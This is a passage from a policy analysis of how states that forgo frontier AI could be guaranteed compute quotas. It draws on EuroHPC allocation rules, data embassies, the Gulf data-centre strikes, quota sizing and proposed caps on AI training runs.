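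Proportional shares still require agreement on the total cost. CSC, the Finnish computing centre that houses LUMI, puts the system's total budget at over €202 million, while EuroHPC has given a figure of €144.5 million. The Flemish payment is 1.7% of the larger sum and 2.4% of the smaller. The same problem arises with LUMI-AI, the successor EuroHPC ordered in 2026. Norway is paying €20.4 million for just over 3% of the machine, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026). That payment is 3.3% of the €612 million budget for the whole initiative, which covers more than hardware, but 5.3% of the €387.8 million contract for the machine. A treaty that promised a share "in proportion to contributions" would have to specify which costs count toward the total.

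A share in one machine also lasts no longer than that machine. EuroHPC may sell or decommission a large system, or transfer it to the host, as early as five years after it passes its acceptance test. LUMI's successor, LUMI-AI, has six member countries, all of them partners in LUMI. Belgium, Iceland, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland have shares in LUMI but are not in the new consortium. They may have other plans, but a state that had permanently given up frontier AI would need a right to a share in each new machine.

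### What a bargain over restraint would have to change

EuroHPC allocates computing time in proportion to financial contributions, but a state in this deal would contribute a promise to forgo frontier AI instead of money. The easiest way to adapt the formula would be for the supplier to pay that state's share. If the United States paid 3% of the cost of a joint machine on Kenya's behalf, Kenya would receive 3% of the computing time. The accounts would record the supplier's spending, and an audit would check whether Kenya had received its hours.

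Kenya might get no say in how the machine was run, though. According to the regulation's preamble, only the Union and the participating states that contribute resources to buying and operating the supercomputers should vote on their purchase and operation. If a compute bargain followed the same principle, only contributors would vote. A state that gave up frontier AI would therefore want the treaty to guarantee it a vote and a veto over any cut to its own share of the compute.

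EuroHPC's half of the machine offers another model. Researchers anywhere in the EU and in certain associated countries can apply for time on it, reviewers choose among the proposals, and publicly funded users pay nothing. A common pool like this could serve many small states without a separate negotiation for each. But a competition guarantees no state any computing time, and countries with strong universities would probably write the winning applications. Europe deals with this by combining the common pool with national shares, so a Norwegian team can draw on Norway's share and also compete for EuroHPC's.

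Emergencies can override the ordinary allocation. At the Union's request, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access for urgent public needs, such as a health crisis, and for cases the Union considers essential to its security and defence. LUMI has a "director's share" for similar purposes, including a large epidemic. Such exceptions are reasonable, but in a bargain between rivals someone would have to decide whose hours to cut, and a hospital system could lose its compute during an epidemic, when it most needed it.

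The newest European rules contain a closer model for a guaranteed quota. In January 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) allowed EuroHPC to support "AI gigafactories", very large data centres that private consortia will build and run. The Union may pay for up to 17% of the computing equipment or promise in advance to buy access time of the same value. Participating countries must at least match the Union's contribution, and access is again proportional to payment. If the Union and one country each paid 17%, each would have 17% of the time and the consortium would keep 66%.

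This promise to buy access must run for at least five years. A supplier government could use the same kind of contract to reserve capacity from a cloud company and assign it to another state, without owning any chips. The gigafactory rules also require the consortium to get consent from a public body, made up of the European Commission and the countries that provide the money, before it moves critical assets out of the EU, changes the site's strategic purpose or undergoes a change of ownership that affects public interests. In a compute bargain, the recipient state could hold a seat on such a body.

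Part of the European model conflicts with forgoing frontier AI. The Union wants gigafactories to develop the largest AI models as well as run them, and the regulation allows it to give free computing time to projects that build open frontier models. If states copied EuroHPC's division of computing time without adding limits on its use, they would be building a shared centre for training the systems they had agreed to forgo.

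### Data embassies and legal immunity

A state that keeps its compute reserve abroad will worry that the host's police or courts could seize it. Governments have faced this problem with data, and one solution is the data embassy, a protected space in a foreign data centre where a state keeps information under its own control.

Estonia has the best-known data embassy. Under an agreement signed with Luxembourg in June 2017, it keeps copies of essential state records, including its population and land registers, on its own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre. If an invasion or a cyberattack disabled the systems in Tallinn, officials could restore the records from abroad. The agreement makes the premises inviolable, so Luxembourg's authorities may not enter without Estonia's consent, or search or seize what is inside. This protection is modelled on the law on diplomatic missions, although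 no diplomats work there.

Saudi Arabia has proposed a broader version. In April 2025 its communications regulator opened a consultation on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which was meant to attract foreign AI computing as well as stored records. The draft described three kinds of hub:

- A *private hub* would be for one foreign government's exclusive use, under that government's law.
- An *extended hub* would have a commercial operator, but the foreign country's law would still apply to it.
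- A *virtual hub* would be an ordinary service provider in Saudi Arabia whose customers' data came under the law of a chosen foreign state.

A state that forgoes frontier AI could use a private hub for chips it owned, or an extended hub for chips that a cloud company owned and ran on its behalf. Under either arrangement, a creditor couldn't get a local court to seize the chips, and a local prosecutor couldn't demand the hospital records stored beside them. The host's intelligence service might still try to get in, but it would be breaking a treaty.

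Immunity of this kind mainly obliges the host to leave the premises alone, but AI chips need much more than that to keep running. They need a steady supply of electricity, which the grid operator might ration in a shortage. They need repairs, so either the host's technicians must have access or the guest state must station its own engineers there. At LUMI, the manufacturer and CSC carry out the basic operations. The chips also wear out and become outdated, and a treaty between the guest and the host can't oblige the United States to license replacements. A guest state would need a separate promise on each point from a government or company able to keep it.

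The comparison with Estonia is also imperfect, because its servers in Luxembourg hold copies. If they failed, the originals in Tallinn would be unaffected, and Estonia could send another set of copies to a third country overnight. A state could not replace a hosted compute reserve this way, because chips can't be copied over the internet, and the reserve may be the only large group of chips it has.

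Inviolability also creates a problem for the supplier, because the guest state could hide a forbidden training run in a room that the host's police may not enter. A compute bargain would therefore need an exception for inspectors, and the guest state would want assurance that they could check how the chips were used without reading private data such as hospital records. The exception should also cover what happens if the guest refuses entry. Suspending service until an inspection takes place would be better than seizure, because the host could reverse it if the suspicion proved false.

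### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Legal protection does little to stop a missile or a drone. In March 2026 Iranian drones targeted three data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. They hit two directly and narrowly missed the third, according to *Who controls data controls the future*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times by the technology executive Bijan Burnard. He describes the attack as the first time a commercial data centre had been a military target.

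Amazon has decided not to restore a damaged "availability zone", one of its three in the Emirates, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *Sovereign AI Will Run Faster on Shared Compute*. An availability zone is a group of data centres with its own power and network connections, so customers who use more than one zone can keep their services running if one fails. The article also cites a Reuters report that the Emirates will probably replace its planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with sites across the country, some underground and protected by air defences.

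Both articles are commentary, and the second comes from the builders of a network that shares computing work among many sites, who have a commercial interest in emphasizing the dangers of concentration. Neither article establishes how many chips were lost or how long customers went without service. Still, the attack and Amazon's decision should change how a state judges a hosted reserve, because a host can keep every promise and still lose the building, and the owner may then decide that rebuilding isn't worth the cost.

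The strikes also affected two countries in the same month, so a state that had split its reserve between Bahrain and the Emirates could have lost capacity in both. The promised reserve might itself attract attacks. If one site supported the public services of twenty states, an enemy of the host could pressure all of them by threatening it.

### Several hosts, neutral hosts and compensation

Spreading a reserve over several countries is the most direct protection, and its cost is easy to calculate. Suppose a state needs 12,000 chips and wants to have that many left after losing any one site. With two sites it needs 12,000 chips at each, or 24,000 in all. With three it needs 6,000 at each, or 18,000, and with four it needs 4,000 at each, or 16,000. In general, with *n* equal sites,

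chips required = quota × *n* ÷ (*n* − 1).

The extra cost of spare chips falls from 100% with two sites to 50% with three and 33% with four. Other customers could use the spare chips if they gave them up in an emergency. Each site would also need an up-to-date copy of the state's models and data, since the chips couldn't run services such as X-ray reading without them.

The calculation assumes that the sites fail independently. Hosts in the same region may be drawn into the same war, as the Gulf strikes showed. Even if the four hosts were far apart, a single order from Washington could close every account if one American company ran all the sites. American companies run most of the world's public cloud hubs, so sites in different countries could easily share an operator. To be independent, the sites would need different operators and, if possible, chips from different suppliers. Few states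 could arrange different chip suppliers, because American chip designs have no rival of comparable size.

Splitting a reserve across several sites has little effect on inference but makes it harder to train a large model. The supplier may welcome this, while a state that had negotiated the right to train mid-sized models would have to ask for at least one site large enough to do it.

A neutral host would reduce the risk that a dispute between the supplier and the recipient interrupts the service. If the United States promised Indonesia compute from a data centre in Switzerland, a trade dispute between Washington and Jakarta would give the Swiss government no reason of its own to cut it off. The host could also check complaints from both sides. But it would need the supplier's permission to import the chips, and its neutrality wouldn't bind the company that owned them. Even a European-owned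 system can depend on American chips. EuroHPC owns LUMI-AI, a Finnish centre will house it and the European manufacturer Bull is building it, but its AI chips come from the American company AMD. If the supplier told a neutral host to stop delivering compute, the host could comply, or continue only until its spare parts ran out.

Neutrality also can't be counted on to protect a site from physical attack. An attacker might strike it because of who owns it or which armies use the company's services. A neutral host therefore helps most against a political cut-off, while distant second sites help most against war, fire and power failures, so neither can replace the other.

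Compensation is cheaper to promise, because the supplier pays only if something goes wrong. Commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier from liability when war destroys its site, so a state would have to insist on payment whatever caused the loss. It would also need to know whom it could hold liable. Under the 2021 regulation, EuroHPC isn't liable for damage that results from a hosting entity's operation of EuroHPC's machines. A country that lost its computing hours through a hosting entity's mistake would have to seek a remedy under the hosting agreement and its own contracts.

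Enforcement is easier inside the EU than it would be between rivals, because EuroHPC and its hosting entities can take disputes to a court whose authority their governments already accept. The United States and a state forgoing frontier AI would have to agree on an arbitrator in advance, and a powerful supplier could refuse to pay. A deposit with a neutral bank, of the kind Justen suggests, would help because the bank could release money automatically when independent meters recorded a shortfall in chip-hours.

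Even prompt payment might not restore the service. EuroHPC launched the tender for LUMI-AI in May 2025, according to EuroHPC JU (2026), and Sigma2 expects the machine to enter operation in the second half of 2027. A state compensated for a destroyed site could therefore wait more than two years for a replacement of that size. It might rent capacity in the meantime, but a war that destroyed several data centres would also raise the price of renting.

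Compensation in compute would be more useful. The supplier could be required to provide replacement chip-hours at another named site within, say, 48 hours, and to pay money only for the gap before they start. There is a small precedent in the gigafactory regulation, under which the private consortium pays in access time for the remaining value of EuroHPC's part of the equipment if it takes that part over. A duty to replace lost hours would also give the supplier a reason to keep spare capacity, because it would have to find the chips itself.

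None of these remedies works instantly, so a state would be wise to run its most urgent services on chips at home. Norway already divides its compute this way. It has its own supercomputer, Olivia, and will have a share of LUMI-AI with more computing power than all of Olivia. A forgoing state could ask for a modest number of delivered chips to keep its hospitals and emergency services running, and take most of its quota as hosted capacity. The supplier could accept this more readily if the delivered chips were far too few for a frontier training run.

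## How large should a state's quota be?

A state has to know how many chips it will get before it can decide how many to keep at home and how many to host abroad. A hypothetical state with 50 million people and a GDP of $500 billion has an income of $10,000 per person, somewhat below the world average. It has hospitals, universities and software companies but no frontier AI programme.

### What to count

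Suppose an agreement grants this state the computing power of 10,000 new H100 chips. Negotiators could write the promise as a number of chips, H100-equivalents, chip-hours, FLOP per year or megawatts, or as a share of the world's stock. All six would describe the same machines on the day of signing, but they would no longer be equivalent two years later.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them running all year could do at most 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Their power draw is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts for roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 kilowatts each. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each.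 At those rates, the state's 10,000 H100s would draw between 11 and 16 megawatts.

| Unit | The quota at signing | Its value two years later, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10,000 | At most 10,000 if nobody replaces them; about 17,000 if the supplier swaps each for a current model |
| H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 10,000, if the supplier replaces failures |
| Chip-hours per year | 87.6 million | Between 10,000 and 17,000, depending on which chips supply the hours |
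| FLOP per year, at peak | 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 10,000 |
| Megawatts | 11 | About 17,000, if new chips replace the old ones |
| Share of the world's stock | 0.05% | About 68,000 |

These figures assume that recent trends continue. Chip performance has improved by 31% a year, according to the *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025) from DSIT, the British government's technology department. A megawatt supported about 500 H100-equivalents in OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2023 and about 900 two years later. The world's stock of computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year, much faster than either, because companies are buying far more chips as well as better ones. If a state's quota stayed fixed at 10,000 H100-equivalents, its share of the world's stock would fall from 0.05% to 0.007% in two years.

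A quota set in chip-hours gives the supplier the most room to deliver slow computing power. A company could meet its full obligation with hours on its oldest machines, so the agreement would have to specify a minimum chip model or convert the hours into H100-equivalents.

A quota stated in FLOPS also needs care, because the same figure can describe two amounts of hardware, one twice the other. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) sets a target of expanding Britain's public AI computers from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS" by 2030, where one exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second. At the H100's ordinary speed, 21 exaFLOPS equals about 10,600 H100-equivalents. But Isambard-AI in Bristol, which provides nearly all of it, has only 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The official figure seems to use the doubled speed that Nvidia advertises for calculations in which the chip can skip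 half the numbers. The 2030 target could therefore mean 212,000 H100-equivalents or about half as many.

Even a carefully defined FLOP figure is a poor measure of how well a chip serves users, because a chip generating text often waits for data from memory. Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index in November 2026 to correct for this. Such an index would suit a quota meant for hospitals and offices better than FLOP/s, but its results depend on the test workload, and the parties would have to agree on a new workload as models change.

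### Replacement and growth

Chips fail, and they become expensive to run compared with newer ones. In July 2025, DSIT expected most of Britain's public research computers to reach the end of their lives within 18 months, and it promised regular replacement and multi-year funding to avoid another "cliff-edge". If the imagined state's chips last five years, the supplier has to deliver 2,000 H100-equivalents a year to keep the quota at 10,000. New Carlisle cost $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the buildings. At that price, replacement would cost $100 million a year, though the actual cost would be lower because the buildings outlast the chips.

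Whether the quota should also grow depends on its purpose. A fixed amount of computing power quickly shrinks relative to the frontier. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched. That is a 3.3-fold increase each year, so even a state with a fixed share of the world's computing power would fall behind the largest single site.

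A state that has given up the frontier may not need its quota to grow. The cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. A hospital that uses AI to summarise patients' records could therefore do the same work with fewer chips each year. But it would benefit only if it could obtain the newer, more efficient models, and a state that can't train them would depend on others to release them. A right to recent models might be worth more to the state than a rising number of chips.

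If the parties do want the quota to grow, they could write a growth rate into the treaty or tie the quota to the measured world stock of computing power. A written rate soon becomes inaccurate. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Negotiators who had used the 2023 rate would have promised a 36-fold rise over two years, while quarterly additions rose about sixfold.

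Tying the quota to the world's stock avoids that mistake but makes an estimate of that stock legally binding. Epoch AI counts chips from five large designers and leaves out smaller ones. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that a fifth of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was not yet in operation, assuming that installation takes about three months. The treaty would need to specify who estimates the stock, what counts towards it and on what date.

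The supplier's bill would also be hard to predict. Keeping the imagined state at 0.05% of the world's stock would require 58,000 more H100-equivalents within two years, costing nearly $3 billion at New Carlisle's prices. A minimum set in H100-equivalents and reviewed every two years would protect the state from decline without committing the supplier to match an investment boom. It would also stop the state's absolute computing power, and so the danger of a breakout, from growing automatically.

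### Ways to divide compute between states

The proposals for compute bargains contain no formula for dividing compute between states, so the arguments for particular formulas come mostly from other fields. Three simple formulas would give every state an equal share, a share proportional to its population, or a share proportional to its GDP. They can be applied to Epoch AI's latest estimate of 20.2 million H100-equivalents using figures of 193 states, 8.3 billion people and a world GDP of $120 trillion. Norway and Bangladesh are useful comparisons because each has a GDP of roughly $500 billion, like the imagined state, but Norway has about 5.6 million people and Bangladesh has about 175 million.

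| Share of the whole world stock, in H100-equivalents | Norway | Imagined state | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per state | 105,000 | 105,000 | 105,000 |
| By population | 14,000 | 122,000 | 426,000 |
| By GDP | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 |

An *equal share* follows the principle of the United Nations General Assembly, where every state has one vote. It greatly favours very small countries. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would receive ten H100-equivalents per person.

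Quotas based on *population* would favour large, poor countries. Although the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) doesn't propose quotas, it comes close to defending this standard when it describes a digital divide in which Europe and North America have 60% of the world's servers but 17% of its people. That comparison only shows unfairness if servers ought to be spread roughly as people are. Population is also hard for a government to exaggerate by much.

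*GDP* favours rich countries, which already find it easiest to buy chips. The argument for it is that commercial demand follows economic activity. DSIT reports that 37% of British information and communications firms and 32% of professional and scientific firms use AI, against an average of 18%. An economy with many such firms can therefore use more chips. The International Monetary Fund is a precedent, since GDP has the largest weight in the formula that guides its members' quotas.

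Private companies own and use most of the world stock, so no supplier could hand out all of it. If the parties set aside a tenth of it, the imagined state would get 12,200 H100-equivalents by population or 8,400 by GDP. The state's quota depends more on the size of this pool than on which of the two formulas is used.

Allocating computing power by *financial contribution*, as EuroHPC does, favours states that can pay. The imagined state could spend 0.1% of its GDP, or $500 million, and receive about 10,000 H100-equivalents at New Carlisle's prices. But if the supplier pays on the state's behalf, this rule can't determine the quota, because the quota is whatever the supplier has agreed to buy.

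Basing the quota on *the capability given up* favours states with advanced programmes, above all China. Justen supports this approach when he argues that a state which sacrifices more will demand more, although he doesn't turn the argument into a number. The supplier could give the state as many chips as it would have used for training. If the imagined state had a project like South Korea's A.X K1, it would get about 1,500 H100-equivalents. If it had only announced a much larger project, the supplier would have to guess how serious the plan was. The formula would reward states for making ambitious announcements. It would also reward them for racing to build before they sign, which is a worry of Justen's.

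*Estimated need* has the most official support. The Tony Blair Institute notes that in 2024 a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund to support access to compute in developing countries. Britain's roadmap directs public compute to national priorities and guarantees a share to its AI Security Institute. Neither uses estimated need to set quotas between states. Doing so would be awkward because a country where few people are online has little measurable demand today, so a formula that counted only existing users would give the smallest quotas to the countries with the least access.

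### Estimating need from the number of users

AI models process text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word. The chips a country needs for chatbots and similar services can be estimated as

chips = users × tokens per user per day × FLOP per token ÷ FLOP per chip per day × allowance for busy hours.

The inputs for the imagined state are assumptions, chosen to be fairly generous about how many people use AI.

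| Input | Assumption | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 25 million | Half the population; in Britain, four in ten adults used chatbots at least monthly in 2025 |
| Tokens per user per day | 20,000, read and written | The equivalent of two long magazine articles |
| FLOP per token | 10<sup>11</sup> | Two operations for each of the 50 billion parameters a large model might use per token |
| FLOP per chip per day | 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | An H100 at 10% of its peak speed, because it often waits for memory |
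| Allowance for busy hours | 3 | People mostly work, and sleep, at the same times |

The users would use 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> tokens a day, which takes 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The state would need about 2,900 H100-equivalents on average and nearly 9,000 during the busiest hours. A tenth of the world's stock, divided among states in proportion to population or GDP, would provide about the right amount.

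Electricity use gives a rough check on the estimate of 2,900 chips. DSIT cites an Epoch AI estimate of 2.5 watt-hours for a query with 10,000 tokens of input. Two such queries a day for each of 25 million people would need 5.2 megawatts on average. The 2,900 chips would draw between 3.2 and 4.6 megawatts, so the two estimates are close, though both depend on guesses about the size of the model.

OpenAI's ratio of chips to users suggests a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the company had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and around one billion users, or 1.7 H100-equivalents per thousand users. At that ratio, 25 million users would need about 42,000. That is probably too high for chatbots, because OpenAI also uses its chips for research and for training frontier models, which the state has agreed not to do. But many of OpenAI's users don't use its products every day, and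 9,000 may well be too low.

Agents would greatly increase the computing power the state needs. Suppose two million office workers, 4% of the population, have agents that each process five million tokens a day while they search files, write software and check their own work. These agents would use 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day, twenty times as many as all the chatbot users together. Even if their work were spread evenly over day and night, they would need another 58,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 67,000. That is still less than the state's GDP share of the whole world stock, but far more than its share of a pool containing one-tenth of that stock.

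A fuller estimate would replace the FLOP calculation with the measured speed of a specific model and chip. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* does this for the whole world. It assumes that every Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chip runs the open model Kimi K2.6, in racks of 72 linked chips, and considers three types of request. A treaty body could do the same for each state and update the model every year. Its engineers would still have to guess how many people will use agents, which affects the estimate more than the choice of chip.

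### How the estimate compares with British demand

Britain offers some evidence of how much compute startups request when a government provides it for free. Its Sovereign AI Fund supports startups and gives them time on public supercomputers. In three months it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in total, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is equivalent to about 7,650 GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, running continuously for a year.

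The average request was for about 335,000 hours of computing time, equivalent to 38 chips running for a year. The UK government had offered up to one million hours per startup, so most applicants probably did not request the maximum. The total is a poor measure of need, however. The computing time was free, so applicants had little reason to limit their requests, and some wanted to build frontier models, which a state that had forgone frontier AI would not allow. The total also covers only startups that applied in one three-month period. If the same number applied every quarter, a year's requests would amount to more than 30,000 chips running for a year.

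Britain has about 70 million people and a GDP of roughly $4 trillion. Scaling its 7,650 chips by population gives 5,500 for the imagined state, while scaling by GDP gives fewer than 1,000. The lower figure seems closer to what startups would need, since a country with an eighth of Britain's GDP is unlikely to have nearly three-quarters as many AI companies. Adding the 9,000 H100-equivalents for chatbots brings the total to between 10,000 and 15,000.

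Projections for the public sector are much higher. McKinsey's modelling suggests that British public services could need up to 0.2 gigawatts of AI compute by 2030, mainly for healthcare. DSIT published the modelling but warned that it is not an agreed government forecast. By DSIT's rule of thumb, one gigawatt runs about a million high-end chips, so 0.2 gigawatts would run about 200,000. The equivalent for the imagined state would be about 140,000 chips by population or 25,000 by GDP. Britain's existing public AI supercomputers have less than a twentieth of the capacity projected for Britain, and McKinsey assumes that hospitals will adopt AI quickly.

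Single medical projects need little computing power. British researchers trained RETFound, a model that finds signs of disease in photographs of the retina, on 1.6 million images in a month. They used 8 to 16 Nvidia A100 chips, and 16 of these older chips equal about five H100s. Because the team lacked compute and secure storage, it shrank the images from 1,000 pixels on each side to 128. Full-size images have 61 times as many pixels, so if the computation had grown in proportion, the team would have needed about 300 H100-equivalents for the month, or 3% of a 10,000-chip quota. A quota of that size could make a real difference to a country's medical research, but it would fall far short of what a workforce that relies on AI agents would need.

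The evidence supports an opening quota of around 10,000 to 15,000 H100-equivalents for the imagined state, with increases if agents or hospital systems raise demand. Population would be a sensible basis for the opening quota because officials can check it easily. Increases could be based on measured use, which is better evidence of need than a forecast but takes time to collect.

### Power, networks, staff and idle chips

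A state can only benefit from chips it can power. The larger estimate of 67,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 105 megawatts. If each person in the imagined state uses 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, the state's average demand is about 14 gigawatts. The chips would add less than 1% to that, but getting that much power to one site would be difficult.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It estimates that going from approval to the first running chips would take about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, not counting any delays from the war in Iran, and 24 months in the United States. Most of the other countries would take between two and three years. A year's delay would reduce an American site's lifetime value by $543 million, more than the site would lose if electricity prices doubled.

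Because of those delays, a state would do better to receive hosted capacity first and take delivery of chips once its own site has power. If the supplier sends chips at signing and the grid connection takes two years, the state loses two-fifths of the chips' five-year working life. Even after the site is connected, the power supply may be unreliable. The Tony Blair Institute reports that countries in sub-Saharan Africa have an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, so a data centre there might need costly batteries or generators.

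Hosted capacity depends on a network connection. Text needs little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, all 25 million chatbot users would exchange roughly two terabytes a day, which averages 185 megabits per second and would fit on one fast home broadband line. Medical scans and video need much more. Distance also adds delay, which matters little for training jobs. But DSIT says some applications need an answer within 15 to 200 milliseconds, and a server on another continent would respond too slowly for a self-driving car. For most public services, a broken undersea cable would be a bigger problem than the normal delay.

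Skilled staff are harder to supply quickly. Engineers have to keep the machines running, adapt programs to them and help hospitals prepare their data. Under its roadmap, Britain pays for national supercomputing centres to do some of this work, and a compute agreement could fund similar teams. But it would be a mistake to send no compute until a country has enough experts. The Tony Blair Institute found that the number of software engineers was growing faster in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Kenya than anywhere else it studied, and warned that countries may lose graduates who can't get compute.

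Idle chips are common even where power and engineers are plentiful. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters, which found that their GPUs were busy only 5% of the time on average. The article is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, a company that sells pooled computing power, and it doesn't say how the analysis chose its clusters. Still, it offers a plausible explanation, which is that companies buy enough capacity for their busiest day and keep what they don't use because they fear they won't get it back.

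A government with a guaranteed quota would have the same fear, particularly if it expected the supplier to take away unused capacity. The supplier could start the imagined state at 10,000 H100-equivalents and promise more once average use had stayed above, say, 60% for six months. It could also let the state lend out idle hours without losing its claim to them. The average should exclude capacity that hospitals hold back for emergencies. Otherwise officials could run pointless jobs on that capacity to raise the average, leaving hospitals with less when they needed it.

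## How do quotas fit with caps on AI training?

A quota doesn't conflict with a cap on individual training runs, because the quota fixes how much compute a state has, while the cap limits how much may go into one model. If the imagined state ran its opening quota of 10,000 H100-equivalents all year at half their peak speed, it would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the fullest version of MIRI's draft treaty, proposes banning any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Under that ban, the state could complete about 300 of the largest permitted runs in a year, or train nothing and use all its chips for inference. Under a cap on the world's total compute, however, any amount guaranteed to one state would leave less for the others.

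### Caps on one run, one cluster and the total

A cap on the size of each training run lets states keep their chips but rules out some uses of them. Even if the chips used to train the Korean model A.X K1 ran at only half speed, its training run was six to ten times MIRI's limit. Under that limit, a state with enough chips to repeat the run would have to use them for something else.

A cap on cluster size limits how many chips can work together. Regulators could restrict the bandwidth between chips or fix the number that may communicate, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. A limit of 1,000 chips would split the imagined state's quota of 10,000 into ten groups. Hospitals and chatbot users would hardly notice, because their requests are small and independent. A university that wanted to train a model on all 10,000 chips would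 have to use one group and wait about ten times as long. Such limits are becoming less of an obstacle to training, however. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite DeepMind research on spreading large training runs over separate sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

A cap on the total, covering all the AI chips in the world or all those in the states that sign, is much rarer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found limits on chip production in only two, Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal and MIRI's draft. MIRI's draft would let the treaty's governing council restrict how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that states could replace old chips and expand modestly without stockpiling.

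Four of the eight proposals give numbers for their thresholds. Two of the four also limit computing speed: *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre's speed limit applies to running a model. The table converts the speed limits from FLOP/s into the equivalent number of H100s at peak 8-bit speed.

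| Proposal | Run needs a licence or monitoring above | Ban on runs above | Speed needs a licence or monitoring above | Ban on speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 16 H100s | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 50 H100s | About 5,000 H100s |
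| Keep the Future Human | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 500 H100s | About 50,000 H100s |

The proposed caps on training differ by a factor of a thousand, so the size of a quota matters more under some than others. With its chips running at half speed, the imagined state would need its whole quota for more than three years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Under the two most permissive proposals, the number of chips would therefore limit its training long before the cap did. Under MIRI's draft, the cap would be the limit, and the state would not be allowed to train a larger model even with ten times as many chips.

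Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had already proposed MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a 2023 draft treaty, which also regulated AI systems above 10<sup>21</sup>. Their ban covered possession and use as well as development, so a state could not have used its quota to run a model above the limit, even one that someone else had trained years earlier. MIRI's draft lets people keep using such models, which makes an inference quota far more valuable.

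### MIRI's thresholds

MIRI's draft treaty does not restrict training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a state must report the run in advance, give officials access to its code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing. The draft also bans post-training (further training of a finished model) above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, even for models that existed before the treaty.

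Training RETFound, the British eye-disease model, took at most about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, close to the point where monitoring begins. Training it on full-size images could take up to 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is still below the level at which training is banned, but even with a guaranteed quota, a health ministry would need permission from Washington and Beijing. The draft allows special exemptions for medical technology and other safe uses, which could make approval the default.

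MIRI's other version of the text, Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, would suit such a ministry better. It gives the decision to an international agency, and if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, that counts as approval. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but the state may appeal against excessive delay.

The limit on post-training leaves plenty of room for ordinary adaptation. Training a model takes about three times as many operations per token as running it. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, a state could train it on about 330 billion tokens of text in its own language before reaching the limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Monitoring would start at about 33 billion tokens.

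The rule on clusters requires states to declare them but sets no maximum size. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the state has declared and opened to monitoring. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one hospital basement would exceed this threshold, as would a single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Monitoring would therefore cover nearly all of any useful quota.

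States would also have to register these chips, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. If the parties used the same register to measure quotas, broken chips could use up part of a state's quota and leave it with less computing power than it was guaranteed, so the quota should count only working chips.

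Under the draft, states should keep their chips at few enough sites for inspectors to cover. A cap on cluster size would lead them to use more sites, and so would a wish to spread their reserves over several hosts in case of war. Four large sites would probably satisfy everyone, but forty small ones would be too many to inspect.

Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a possible reward for joining. They do not specify how much access, so a quota would add that detail without contradicting their draft.

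### Why these numbers?

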